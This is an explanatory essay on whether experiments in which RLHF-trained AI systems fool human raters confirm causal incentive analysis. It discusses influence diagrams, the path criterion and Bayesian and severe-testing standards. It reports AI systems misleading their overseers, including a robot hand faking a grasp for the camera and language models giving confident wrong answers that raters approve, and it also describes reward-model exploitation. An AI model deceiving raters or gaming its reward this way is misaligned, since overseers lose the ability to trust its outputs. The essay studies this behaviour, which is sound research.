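# Do experiments in which AI systems fool human raters test the predictions of causal incentive analysis?

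## Background: training on human judgement and drawing it as a causal diagram

Causal incentive analysis uses a diagram of how an AI system receives its reward to work out which parts of the world the system could benefit from influencing. Those parts often include people. Many AI systems learn from human judgements of their outputs, and such a system might get more reward by making bad work look good. Several experiments have produced trained systems that fool the people judging them, and people often cite these results as confirming the analysis. Whether they do depends on what the analysis predicts and what each experiment compared.

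*Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's June 2017 announcement by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes an early case. OpenAI and DeepMind had developed a way to train simulated robots from human choices between short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it instead put its hand between the camera and the object so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". The people comparing the clips had trouble judging distance, so the developers added thick white lines to the scene, which they report fixed the problem. They give no figure for how often the robot's trick worked and describe no comparison run, and the main text of the accompanying research paper does not mention the robot.

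### How training on human feedback works

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm scores a system's behaviour with a number called the reward, then adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The rule the system uses to choose its outputs is called its policy. In an arcade game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for scrambling an egg or answering a question well, but people can recognise a good result. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its training signal from people, called raters, who judge the system's behaviour. Sometimes a program stands in for the raters.

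Raters cannot watch everything a system does in training, which can run to thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained a second program, the reward model, to predict which behaviour the rater will prefer. Its predictions serve as the policy's reward.

Training runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in its simulated world, and a standard algorithm updates it to raise the predicted reward. The second picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a rater, who marks one as better, calls them equal or declares them incomparable. The third keeps refitting the reward model to all the choices collected so far. The hired raters took three to five seconds per choice on average. On simulated robot tasks with a known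 score, training on 700 choices came close to matching training on the score itself. Teaching the policy to do a backflip took about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy built up some 70 hours of simulated experience. According to DeepMind (2017), a person had to review around 0.1% of the behaviour, and the reward model alone scored the rest.

The fitting rests on a statistical assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the total reward that the model predicts over clip A. Then

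P(rater prefers A to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

If two clips have equal predicted reward, raters should pick each one half the time. If one clip's predicted reward is higher by 2, they should pick it about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

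That allowance covers lapses of attention, but not a mistake that every rater makes about the same sort of clip, such as thinking a hand is holding something because it looks that way from the camera's position. Such a mistake can't be distinguished from a preference in the recorded choices, so the reward model learns it as one.

Language models go through much the same training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe: developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences between pieces of text and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Most also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

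reward = reward model's score − λ × (divergence from the starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how differently the two models spread their probabilities over possible outputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers need a penalty like this because the score can keep rising after the real quality of the outputs has begun to fall, which Lambert calls over-optimization. RLHF is now one of several training stages. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers also train on the result of the check, which requires no rater.

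### Correctness, approval and the proxy reward

Saying that a system has fooled a rater requires distinguishing three quantities. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback leads people to approve more wrong answers, and it gives each quantity a symbol. R\* is correctness, which is what the developers want, such as a program that works or an answer that is true. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, which is too expensive for training. R^human is the approval of an individual rater who has limited time, takes shortcuts, misses subtle errors and tends to be too kind to answers that are assertive, flattering or long. R^train is the proxy reward, a cheap automatic score that developers derive from human ratings and use in training.

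Some technical work, such as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), compares only a proxy reward and a "ground truth" reward. For RLHF, the paper takes the ground truth to be a function that captures human preferences. This is enough for studying a faulty reward model. But if "preferences" means the choices that raters make, this setup cannot represent a fooled rater, because whatever the rater picks is right by definition.

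The gaps between the three quantities can appear independently. In one set of runs, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. On the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies became very long. The reward model had no comparisons of the behaviour that the policy later developed. Rater error was not the cause, because a program that answered from the true game score stood in for the rater. Lambert mentions a cruder example, in which language models repeat rare tokens (fragments of text) because a quirk of the reward model gives them a high score, even though any reader would immediately reject the result.

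Raters' approval can also differ from correctness in ways that don't benefit the system. On another game, Qbert, training on real raters' choices failed to produce a policy that could beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were too confusing to judge.

The robot hand case is different because the raters approved even though the hand held nothing. A fooled rater, in this sense, is one who approves an output that is wrong by an independent standard. Wen and colleagues consider this worse than fooling only the reward model, since people can then still notice bad outputs and discard them. They also consider it harder to bring about, because the policy trains on the proxy reward, and whatever it learns to exploit there must also work on human judges it has never trained against.

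### The setup as a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows what can affect what in a setup like this. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a graph of nodes and arrows, with no loops and three kinds of node. Decision nodes, usually squares, are the system's choices. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, are the quantities whose expected sum the system maximizes. Round nodes represent everything else that matters. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, marks information available at the moment of choice. Any other arrow means that the first thing can causally affect the second. A policy is optimal if it maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes.

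For a system that learns from a rater, a small version looks like this:

decision → output → rater's belief → approval → reward

For the robot, the decision is how to move the arm, and the output is the video clip. The clip affects what the rater believes, for example, that the hand is holding the object. That belief affects which clip the rater approves, and the approval affects the reward through the reward model.

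The diagram needs a separate node for whether the hand is actually holding the object. The arm's movements affect the grip, and the grip affects what the clip shows, but no arrow runs directly from the grip to the reward. The movements can therefore raise the reward by two routes. One goes through the grip, when the hand closes on the object and the clip shows it being held. The other bypasses the grip and depends on where the hand is positioned in front of the camera. The developers wanted the first route, but the two look alike to the rater.

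Everitt and colleagues use a graph of the same shape for a recommender system on social media, where the choice of posts affects a user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks that count as reward. An influence channel is a causal path from the decision, through some state of a person, to the reward, and the formal criterion for an incentive depends on whether such a path exists. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) applies the same technique to reward modelling and several quite different training proposals, so that readers can compare their objectives and causal assumptions.

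Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, distinguish the graph, which gives the structure, from a model, which adds the probability of each value of a node given the nodes that point into it. OpenAI's repair of the robot shows how much can depend on those probabilities. The white lines made a hand in front of an object less likely to pass for a grip. The clip still affected the rater's belief, and the belief still affected the reward, so the same graph describes the robot before and after the repair.

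Whether the rater belongs in the causal diagram depends on when the rating happens. In the 2017 setup, raters kept judging new clips as the policy changed, so the policy could affect its reward through their beliefs. In the basic recipe for language models, the raters finish first, and a fixed reward model then scores every output. The arrow now runs directly from the output to the proxy reward, and what a person would believe on reading the new outputs can't change the score. Even without that path through raters' beliefs, the finished policy may still fool people, because the reward model reflects the raters' weaknesses. Experiments that left out influence on feedback were long the norm. *REALab* (2020), a paper on systems that tamper with their own feedback, says that any real feedback mechanism can be influenced, but that most reinforcement learning experiments of the time did not allow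 for this.

### Why a fooled rater need not test the analysis

Incentive analysis identifies what the best possible policy could gain from in a given setup, while an experiment shows what one policy did after one course of training. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this difference in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. They describe the analysis as an imperfect way of predicting behaviour that assumes the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals, and they recommend it for assessing whole training regimes rather than individual trained models.

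If the robot had learned to grasp properly, the path through the rater's belief would still exist, because a real grasp also earns its reward by convincing the rater. Training might never have found the camera trick, or a real grasp might have looked at least as good on video, in which case even an optimal policy might have had no reason to fake one. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) expect goals of this sort to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. Good behaviour from a weak system therefore neither supports nor contradicts the analysis.

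The robot fooled its raters and the causal diagram contained the path, but this doesn't show that the path explains why they were fooled. First, a policy that is still learning to grasp will often have its hand near the object without holding it, which looks like a grip from some angles whether or not raters' approval ever encouraged it. Second, the reward model might have overrated "hand close to object" because it generalized badly, as happened in Pong with a rater that made no errors. Third, raters may have approved clips of the false grip, so that the reward model learned to score it highly and the policy learned to produce more of it, which is what people usually have in mind when they retell the story. The white lines somewhat favour this third explanation, because helping raters perceive depth would do less for a policy that merely found grasping difficult. It is hard to say more without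 a comparison run.

Such a run would train a second robot the same way, except that the camera view could no longer mislead the rater about the grip. For example, a sensor in the fingers could show the rater whether the hand was holding anything. If the second robot grasped the object while the first one faked it, the misleading view would explain the difference. If both ended up with an empty hand in front of the camera, something else would have to explain the result.

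## What the causal analysis predicts and what it rules out

Causal incentive analysis concerns one variable at a time, such as the rater's belief about the grip. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the expected reward of the best possible policy depends on the effect its decision has through that variable. "Instrumental" means that influencing the variable is a means of getting reward, not the goal itself.

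### The definition

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define the incentive with a nested counterfactual, a hypothetical situation in which one decision affects the outcome through a single variable while a different decision affects it in every other way. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and both affect the students' test results. The nested counterfactual is what the results would have been if the lecture had stayed offline but attendance had been the same as for an online lecture. The students would have no recording to study from, but the only ones in the room would be those who would have come even if there were one.

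For a system with a single decision D, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, given the observations pa^D, if for every optimal policy π\*

E_π\*[U_{X_d} | pa^D] ≠ E_π\*[U | pa^D]

The symbols have these meanings:

- U is the total reward, the sum of all the utility nodes.
- pa^D is what the system observes before it decides, such as a user's question. (The letters stand for "parents", the nodes with arrows into D.)
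- E_π\*[… | pa^D] is an average over everything left to chance, when the system observes pa^D and follows π\*.
- d is an alternative decision.
- X_d is the value that X would take if the decision were d.
- U_{X_d} is the reward if X took that value while everything else followed from the decision that π\* makes.

The right-hand side is the optimal policy's ordinary expected reward. The left-hand side is its expected reward when X alone is replaced by the value it would have had under decision d. If X is the rater's trust and the optimal policy argues confidently, the left-hand side could be the expected reward when the system answers confidently but the rater trusts it only as much as they would have after a hesitant answer.

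The formula doesn't specify which d to use. Carey and colleagues' earlier version of the definition is more explicit. It requires the two sides to differ for at least one alternative decision, in at least one set of observations that can actually occur. This must hold for every optimal policy, so there is no incentive if any optimal policy gets the same reward after every such swap.

A swap like this makes sense only if everything else, including the rater, stays the same. Everitt and colleagues therefore represent all randomness with background variables, such as how tired the rater is. Once these have values, the policy determines the decision, and fixed functions determine everything else. Statisticians call the resulting quantity a natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable.

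Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in words what an incentive on X is in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They imagine that the system has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in all other ways. There is an incentive on X if the copy that acts through X affects the reward.

### The path criterion

Checking the inequality requires knowing how likely each answer is to win the rater's trust and how much reward that trust brings. Developers rarely know this, but they often know roughly what affects what, and they can answer part of the question from the graph alone.

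A graph *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if at least one choice of functions and probabilities that fits the graph produces the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits the incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node:

D → … → X → … → U

The "only if" direction, called soundness, has a short proof. If no path leads from D to X, then X has the same value whatever the decision, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the reward, then changing X does not affect the reward. In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal for every policy.

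To prove the "if" direction, called completeness, Everitt and colleagues take any graph with such a path and choose numbers that produce the incentive. The decision is 0 or 1, each node along the path copies the node before it, and everything else is always 0. The reward then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a reward of 1. Swapping in the value that X would have had under decision 0 sends a 0 along the rest of the path, and the reward falls to 0. One such example, however artificial, is enough for the proof. Completeness also means that no test that uses only the graph can be sharper, because some numbers produce the incentive whenever the path exists.

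The theorem is therefore much better at ruling out incentives than at predicting them. If the graph has no path, the incentive can't exist, whatever numbers are assigned to the graph. A path shows only that some numbers would produce the incentive, and the actual numbers may not be among them. For example, if every answer leaves the rater equally trusting, or if trust makes no difference to approval, there is no incentive on trust even though the graph allows one.

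Exact coincidences of this kind are probably rare. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues concede that a graph can overstate incentives, but they cite a related result from 1995. Christopher Meek showed that when a graph permits two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent under almost all probability distributions on that graph. Everitt and colleagues think a similar result likely holds for incentives. If so, nearly every setup with a path has some incentive, but it might amount to only a thousandth of a point of reward. An experiment that merely detects an incentive where the graph has a path would then be very weak confirmation of the analysis.

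The graph for the robot hand admits an incentive to influence the rater's belief and an incentive to influence whether the hand really holds the object, because a real grip changes the clip. The criterion therefore can't distinguish the influence the developers wanted, on the grip, from the influence they were worried about, on the rater's belief.

The criterion excludes variables that would be useful to control but that the system can't affect. In the recommender example, a user's original opinions affect the clicks, but they precede the recommender's choice of posts, so the recommender has no incentive to control them. It can have an incentive to control the opinions the user holds after seeing the posts. The 2019 paper used a broader concept that covered anything the system would benefit from controlling if it could. Carey and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a chess program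 would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately.

### Removing a path

Without a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are, so a designer can try to remove the path. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks a separately trained model predicts, rather than for the user's actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then brings no extra reward. This only works if the model predicts what the user would click with their original opinions. If earlier posts had already changed the opinions of the users in its training data, its predictions may reflect those changes.

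Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes a variant that rewards the clicks the user would have made after seeing inert posts, which don't change the user's preferences. Nobody can observe those clicks, so developers would have to infer them from behaviour under further assumptions. The variant removes only the incentive to change the user's opinions, which could still change by accident. Carey considers it an open question when those opinions would be robust enough for the method to work.

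A designer can cut the path on either side of the variable. Everitt and colleagues show this with a question-answering system that predicts a share price and earns reward if the prediction comes true. People who read the prediction trade on it, so the system could gain by making self-fulfilling predictions. Under a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, a coin toss decides what happens to each answer. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads it, and a machine later compares it with the real price and sets the reward. The path from the answer through the market to the reward is therefore never complete, because on heads the market doesn't affect the reward and on tails the answer doesn't affect the market.

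### A worked example with trust

Suppose a system can either acknowledge doubt about an answer or argue for it confidently. If it acknowledges doubt, the rater's trust is high with probability 0.5. If it argues confidently, the probability is 0.8. The expected reward is 0.9 when trust is high and 0.4 when trust is low. Confidence also costs 0.05, perhaps because an automatic check penalizes overstatement. The graph has a path from the decision through trust to the reward, and a separate arrow from the decision to the reward for the penalty. The expected rewards are

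confidence: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.75

doubt: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

so the optimal policy argues confidently. To test for an incentive on trust, keep the confident answer and its penalty but give the rater the trust that doubt would have produced. The expected reward is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.60. This differs from 0.75, so the incentive is present.

Of 100 hypothetical raters, 50 trust the system after either answer, 30 trust it only after a confident answer, and 20 never trust it. The swap affects only the 30, each of whom gives 0.5 less reward on average, so the average loss across all 100 is 0.15.

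With the channel cut, trust is high with probability 0.5 whatever the system does. This might happen if raters formed their opinion of the system before reading any of its answers. Acknowledging doubt still yields 0.65, but expressing confidence yields only 0.60, so the optimal policy switches to acknowledging doubt.

Now suppose that confident prose gets a bonus of 0.05 instead of a penalty of 0.05, because raters like it whether or not they trust its source. Confidence then earns a reward of 0.85 with the channel and 0.70 without it, while doubt earns 0.65 either way. The optimal policy is to argue confidently in both cases, so an experimenter who cut the channel would see no change in behaviour. But the incentive is still there and is exactly as large as before, because swapping in the trust that doubt would have produced lowers the reward from 0.85 to 0.70.

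If confidence carries a penalty of 0.20, the optimal policy acknowledges doubt with or without the channel. There is still an incentive on trust, because a hesitant answer that produced the trust of a confident one would earn 0.80 instead of 0.65. The definition requires only that swapping the trust change the reward, whether it raises or lowers it, so an optimal policy can be subject to the incentive while giving up some of the rater's trust.

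| Effect of confidence on reward, apart from trust | With the channel: confidence / doubt | Trust fixed at 0.5: confidence / doubt | Optimal answer, with → without the channel | Incentive on trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.65 | confidence → doubt | yes |
| +0.05 | 0.85 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.65 | confidence → confidence | yes |
| −0.20 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.65 | doubt → doubt | yes |

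With these probabilities, cutting the channel reverses the optimal choice only if the penalty for confidence is greater than 0 and less than 0.15, but the incentive is present whatever the size of the penalty.

Behaviour can also change when there was no incentive. Suppose a plain answer gets a reward of 0.65 however much the rater trusts the system, and leaves trust high. A boastful answer would get 0.9 from a trusting rater and 0.4 from a distrustful one, but boasting always destroys trust. The optimal policy answers plainly, and since its reward doesn't depend on trust, there is no instrumental control incentive on trust. But if an experimenter fixes trust at high, boasting gets 0.9 and becomes optimal, while plain answers remain optimal if trust is fixed at low. So the result of cutting a channel can depend on the level at which the experimenter fixes the rater's state.

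An incentive and a change of behaviour when the channel disappears are therefore different things, and neither implies the other. Carey defines two notions of intent that come closer to the question about behaviour. Both compare the chosen policy with a worse alternative:

- There is *additive intent* to influence trust if the alternative would do at least as well as the chosen policy once it produced the chosen policy's level of trust.
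- There is *subtractive intent* if the chosen policy would do no better than the alternative once it produced only the alternative's level of trust.

When confidence carries a penalty of 0.05, both kinds of intent are present, because doubt with the higher trust would earn 0.80, more than confidence's 0.75, and confidence with the lower trust would earn 0.60, less than doubt's 0.65. When confidence brings a bonus of 0.05, neither kind is present. In the boasting example, only additive intent is present, which fits the intuition that the system avoids boasting to keep the rater's trust.

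Carey proves that the same path criterion applies to both kinds of intent and to the incentive, so distinguishing the three requires numerical values as well as the graph. Intent also depends on a model of what the system believes about the world, while the incentive depends on how the world actually is. Definitions of exploitation that compare behaviour with what it would be in a world without influence are closer to intent in this respect, so an experiment that uses one may find no exploitation even when there is an incentive.

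### Limits of the criterion

The criterion applies to optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption of perfect rationality almost always unrealistic, but defend it by arguing that behaviour should approach the rational ideal as intelligence increases.

The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. The gap of 0.15 in the trust example came from the example's numbers, and the graph would be the same if the gap were 0.0015. The graph alone doesn't show whether the incentive on a rater's trust is stronger than the incentive on the quality of the answer, which is often what developers most want to know.

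The definition covers a single decision, but a conversation involves many. One option is to treat the whole policy as one decision, but this doesn't show at which step the incentive arises. The other is to hold all the other decisions fixed, but then the answer depends on how they are fixed. In Carey's example, a lock opens only on the combination 9, 9. There is an incentive on the second digit if the first digit entered is 9, but not if it is 8, because then nothing can open the lock. Similarly, a system might gain from winning a user's trust early in a conversation only if it later makes claims that the user has to take on trust. A missing path supports a more robust conclusion. Carey treats the other decisions as ordinary variables and shows that if the graph then has no path from a decision through the variable to the reward, there is no incentive at that decision, whatever the policy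 does elsewhere.

All of this assumes that the graph is right. Everitt and colleagues note that developers can work out much of its structure from their own design, since they decide what the reward depends on. But even someone who knows exactly how a system works may be able to draw it in more than one way. Carey discusses a system trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the reward node is the real future reward, the path from action to reward runs through the future state of the world, and the graph admits an incentive on that state. If the reward node is the estimate, the graph treats the effect on the future state as a side effect and admits no incentive on it. The system is the same in both graphs, and the way it shapes the future may be just as finely tuned to its goal. *Incentives from a causal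 perspective*, by Everitt and colleagues, describes a similar case in which one part of a system chooses actions and another part scores them. The part that chooses behaves as if it had an incentive to control the state of the world, although the single-decision criterion rules one out.

The same difficulty arises when developers keep refitting the reward model during training. A single output can't change its own score by changing what a rater later believes, but the policy can affect later scores this way over the whole training run. So whether the graph has a path through the rater depends on whether its decision node represents one output or the policy over the entire run.

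Side effects do not count as instrumental control. With a fixed reward model, no causal path to the reward runs through the reader's belief, so the theorem rules out an incentive to control that belief, whatever numerical values are assumed. If the policy still fools its readers, it does so as a side effect, which neither confirms nor contradicts the theorem.

Carey has a separate concept for this, the impact incentive. It is present if every optimal policy moves a variable more than some threshold away from where a chosen baseline policy would leave it, whether or not the movement helps to earn reward. A graph admits an impact incentive whenever the variable and the reward are both downstream of the decision, even on separate branches. In Carey's example, a recommender shows persuasive videos because users already like to click on them, and the videos change the users' preferences as a side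 effect. The fixed reward model fits this description, and if its readers end up fooled, the graph supports no stronger explanation than an impact incentive.

### What would count against the prediction

The theorem is mathematical, so no experiment can refute it. An experiment tests a prediction that follows from the theorem and three assumptions: that the graph and its numbers describe the setup correctly, that training brought the policy close to optimal, and that the measurements capture what they are supposed to. If a result contradicts the prediction, any of the three assumptions could be wrong.

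Honest behaviour in a setup with a path does not contradict the analysis, because the graph shows only that an incentive exists for some numbers. To derive a prediction that could fail, an experimenter needs either a graph without a path or an estimate of the numbers. The table uses the version of the trust example in which confidence carries a penalty of 0.05.

| Observation that goes against the prediction | Fault in the graph or its numbers | Fault in the assumption of optimality | Fault in the measurement |
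|---|---|---|---|
| Trust can't respond to the answers, but the trained policy still argues confidently | Answers still affect trust by a route that the experimenter overlooked, or confidence pays for another reason | The policy kept a habit from earlier training | The classifier mistakes clear writing for confidence |
| Trust can respond to the answers, but the trained policy acknowledges doubt | Confidence wins less trust than the experimenter assumed | Training never found the better policy | The classifier misses subtle forms of confidence |
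| The policy argues confidently, but giving raters the trust that doubt would have produced doesn't lower its reward | Trust doesn't affect these raters' approval | The trained policy differs from the optimal one and doesn't benefit from trust | The intervention changed what raters reported about their trust, not the trust itself |

The first observation would be the most troublesome for the analysis, because no optimal policy would give up reward for trust it can't gain. The second is much easier to reconcile with the analysis, because training can fail to find a behaviour that would increase reward. The third concerns the incentive most directly. It requires an experimenter to change the raters' trust without changing the answers they read, for instance by telling some of them that the system has a poor record.

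An experimenter can rule out some of these excuses in advance. If a program stands in for the rater, the experimenter has written the rule by which trust changes and can read the level of trust at any moment, which leaves little doubt about the graph or the measurement. In a very small setup, the experimenter can also compute the optimal policy and its outcome. The experiment then tests only whether an ordinary training algorithm comes close enough to the optimum for the calculation to predict what it learns. With human raters, the graph, the measurement and the optimality of the policy are all uncertain. A surprising result could be due to any of the three unless the experimenter also measures how trust responds to the answers and how approval responds to trust.

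## What a fooled rater shows on its own

If a policy behaves honestly where the graph has a path, a defender of the analysis can blame the graph, the training or the measurement. If the policy fools its raters, hardly anyone looks for a fault, although the result is just as hard to interpret. People cite it in support of four different claims:

- The path criterion is correct as mathematics.
- A particular graph describes a particular training setup.
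- The system learns well enough for the incentives of an optimal policy to predict its behaviour.
- The policy fools its raters because training rewarded it for fooling them.

### What each claim needs

The path criterion is a theorem, so finding that a policy fools a rater can't confirm it, and finding that a policy is honest can't refute it.

Whether a graph describes a setup is an empirical question. Testing the arrows that run through a rater's mind requires measuring how her belief responds to the output and how her approval responds to her belief. A fooled rater provides neither measurement. Suppose a rater approves a wrong answer that lists forty references. She may believe the answer, or she may have run out of time and approved it because it looked thorough. The path runs through her belief that the answer is correct only in the first case. Studying the policy's behaviour more closely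 won't reveal which case occurred. Carey and colleagues cite an argument from 2019 that nobody can infer incentives without making causal assumptions.

An experimenter can test whether a system learns well enough by comparing its policy with an optimal one. If nobody can calculate the optimum, the experimenter can check whether further training moves behaviour in the predicted direction. A fooled rater may even be evidence against near-optimal learning. If the system could have found correct answers, and those would convince raters more often than wrong ones, then a policy that gives convincing wrong answers gets less reward than it could.

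When researchers program a small artificial world to match a graph, their experiment can test only the learner. Sitzia and Sugden similarly argue that when economists test a theoretical model by recreating it in the laboratory, they test general components of the theory, not what the model implies about the part of the economy it is supposed to explain. Likewise, a result from an artificial world doesn't show that the graph fits the training of a commercial chatbot.

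The claim about the cause doesn't follow from the other three. An optimal policy may fool people for some other reason, such as raters liking confident prose, and a mediocre learner may pick up a trick because the trick was rewarded. To find the cause, an experimenter needs a severed-channel baseline, which is the same training run except that the system's outputs can't affect the rater state in question.

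Critics of an experiment can therefore accept much of the theory behind it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, agree that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They consider this clear in theory and say it has happened in deployed systems optimized for user feedback. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows much about whether standard RLHF leads models to act on those incentives.

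### How much a result should change belief

In everyday speech, a result confirms a claim if it fits the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes a stricter, probabilistic notion, on which evidence e confirms a hypothesis h if it makes h more probable than before:

P(h | e) > P(h)

A confirmed hypothesis can still be improbable. A positive test for a very rare disease raises the probability that the patient has it, but the patient may still be more likely to be healthy.

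One common measure of the strength of confirmation is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of h after the evidence = odds of h before × P(e | h) / P(e | not h)

Let h be the incentive account of some setup: the reward for fooling raters makes the policy fool them more than it otherwise would. Suppose a researcher gives this account a probability of 50% before the experiment. All the numbers that follow are invented. If the account is true, the policy will fool its raters with probability 0.9. If it is false, the probability is still 0.6, because raters approve wrong answers for many other reasons. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the researcher's belief after seeing fooled raters should be

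0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

Now suppose the experimenter also trains a policy with the influence channel cut, and raters approve far fewer of its wrong answers. This contrast has probability 0.7 if the account is true. It could fail to appear because the study used too few raters or left part of the channel open. If the account is false, the contrast has probability 0.1, since cutting the channel might have changed something else. The ratio is 7, and belief rises to

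0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875

| Result (invented numbers) | Probability if the account is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fools its raters | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Policy doesn't fool its raters | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Contrast with and without the channel | 0.7 | 0.1 | 87.5% |
| No contrast | 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% |

If a result confirms a hypothesis, the absence of that result must count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a psychiatrist who takes a child's report of abuse as evidence of the father's guilt, and the lack of a report as evidence of guilt too. A researcher makes the same mistake if they think fooled raters support the incentive account but wouldn't lower their belief in it at all after an experiment in which the system was honest.

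However, seeing fooled raters can change belief in the account much more than not seeing them. If fooled raters had probability 0.1 under the account and 0.01 otherwise, seeing them would raise belief from 50% to 91%, while not seeing them would lower it only to 48%. So a weak system's honesty can be slight evidence against the account even where its dishonesty would be strong evidence for it. This requires that fooled raters be rare unless the reward encourages them, but raters who judge difficult work in a few minutes will approve some wrong answers from almost any system.

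Many weak results could make up for the lack of a comparison if the experiments are independent given whether the account is true. Their ratios can then be multiplied, so five experiments that fooled their raters, with a ratio of 1.5 each, would together raise belief in the account from 50% to 88%, about as much as the single contrast. But if all five have the same flaw, the last four add little.

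In medicine, for example, studies repeatedly found less heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy after menopause. These women were also healthier, better educated and less often obese than those who didn't take it. When researchers later ran a large randomized trial, they found that the therapy increased the risk of heart disease. The earlier studies had kept finding the same result because they shared the same bias.

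### Whether the claim could have failed

The philosopher Deborah Mayo uses the hormone example to argue for a different standard. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) asks whether a test would probably have exposed a claim's flaws if it had any. In its weak form, her standard says that people have no evidence for a claim if they have done nothing to rule out the ways it could be false. Her example of a violation is a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. A researcher does something similar if they train a policy, search its outputs for wrong answers that raters approved, and present those as the effect of the reward. Raters make mistakes, so the search would have found such answers whatever the training had rewarded.

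Under the strong form of the requirement, there is evidence for a claim when it has passed a test that was highly capable of finding it wrong. Mayo imagines weighing herself on three scales before and after a trip abroad. All three show a gain of at least four pounds. Both before and after the trip, they also register three extra pounds when she holds three copies of a one-pound book. If a scale had gone wrong, the books would very likely have revealed it, so she has good evidence that she gained weight. A severed-channel baseline provides a similar check on the reward's role, because it could show that the raters would have approved the wrong answers anyway.

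A claim can be probable and still be poorly tested. Long before 2012, physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed, but they didn't regard its existence as well tested until about that year. Given the probabilities above, a researcher who is already 95% sure of the incentive account will be 97% sure after seeing fooled raters. Very little of that confidence comes from the experiment, because most of it comes from the theory.

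On the experiment itself, the Bayesian and the severe tester largely agree. Both need to know how likely raters would be to be fooled if the reward for fooling them had no effect. The invented value of 0.6 hides a difficulty, because "the account is false" covers every other explanation, and some of these make fooled raters more likely than others do, so it makes no single prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that methods like Mayo's are most credible in controlled experiments, where researchers can deliberately keep out interfering factors. Researchers can only do this if they know which factors to look for.

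### Other reasons why raters approve wrong answers

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals that nobody intended. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers recorded the most impressive signs without asking how often such signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly giving Nim cues. Terrace also suspected that apes had learned to keep signing until a treat arrived.

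When an AI system fools a rater, people think first of reward as the explanation, but at least four more mundane explanations could also account for the result. With the apes, reward was itself the mundane explanation, and enthusiasts had overlooked it.

The model may have misled people before the training began. Language models learn from human writing, much of which is confident and some of which is wrong, so the starting model might fool raters as often as the trained one. An experimenter can check by showing raters unlabeled outputs from both models in random order. If the trained model fools raters more often, something in the training caused the increase, though not necessarily the reward for fooling raters.

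A model may also lack the ability or the information to be right. Chandna and colleagues raise this objection to the study by Wen and colleagues, in which most of the question-answering prompts left out text that the model needed. Such a model will give many wrong answers even if training makes it honest. Ignorance explains why the answers are wrong, but not why the model gave them instead of admitting that it didn't know. If training taught it to bluff because bluffing was rewarded more, the incentive account is at least partly right. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could supply the missing information, or keep it missing and see what the model does when raters can spot a bluff.

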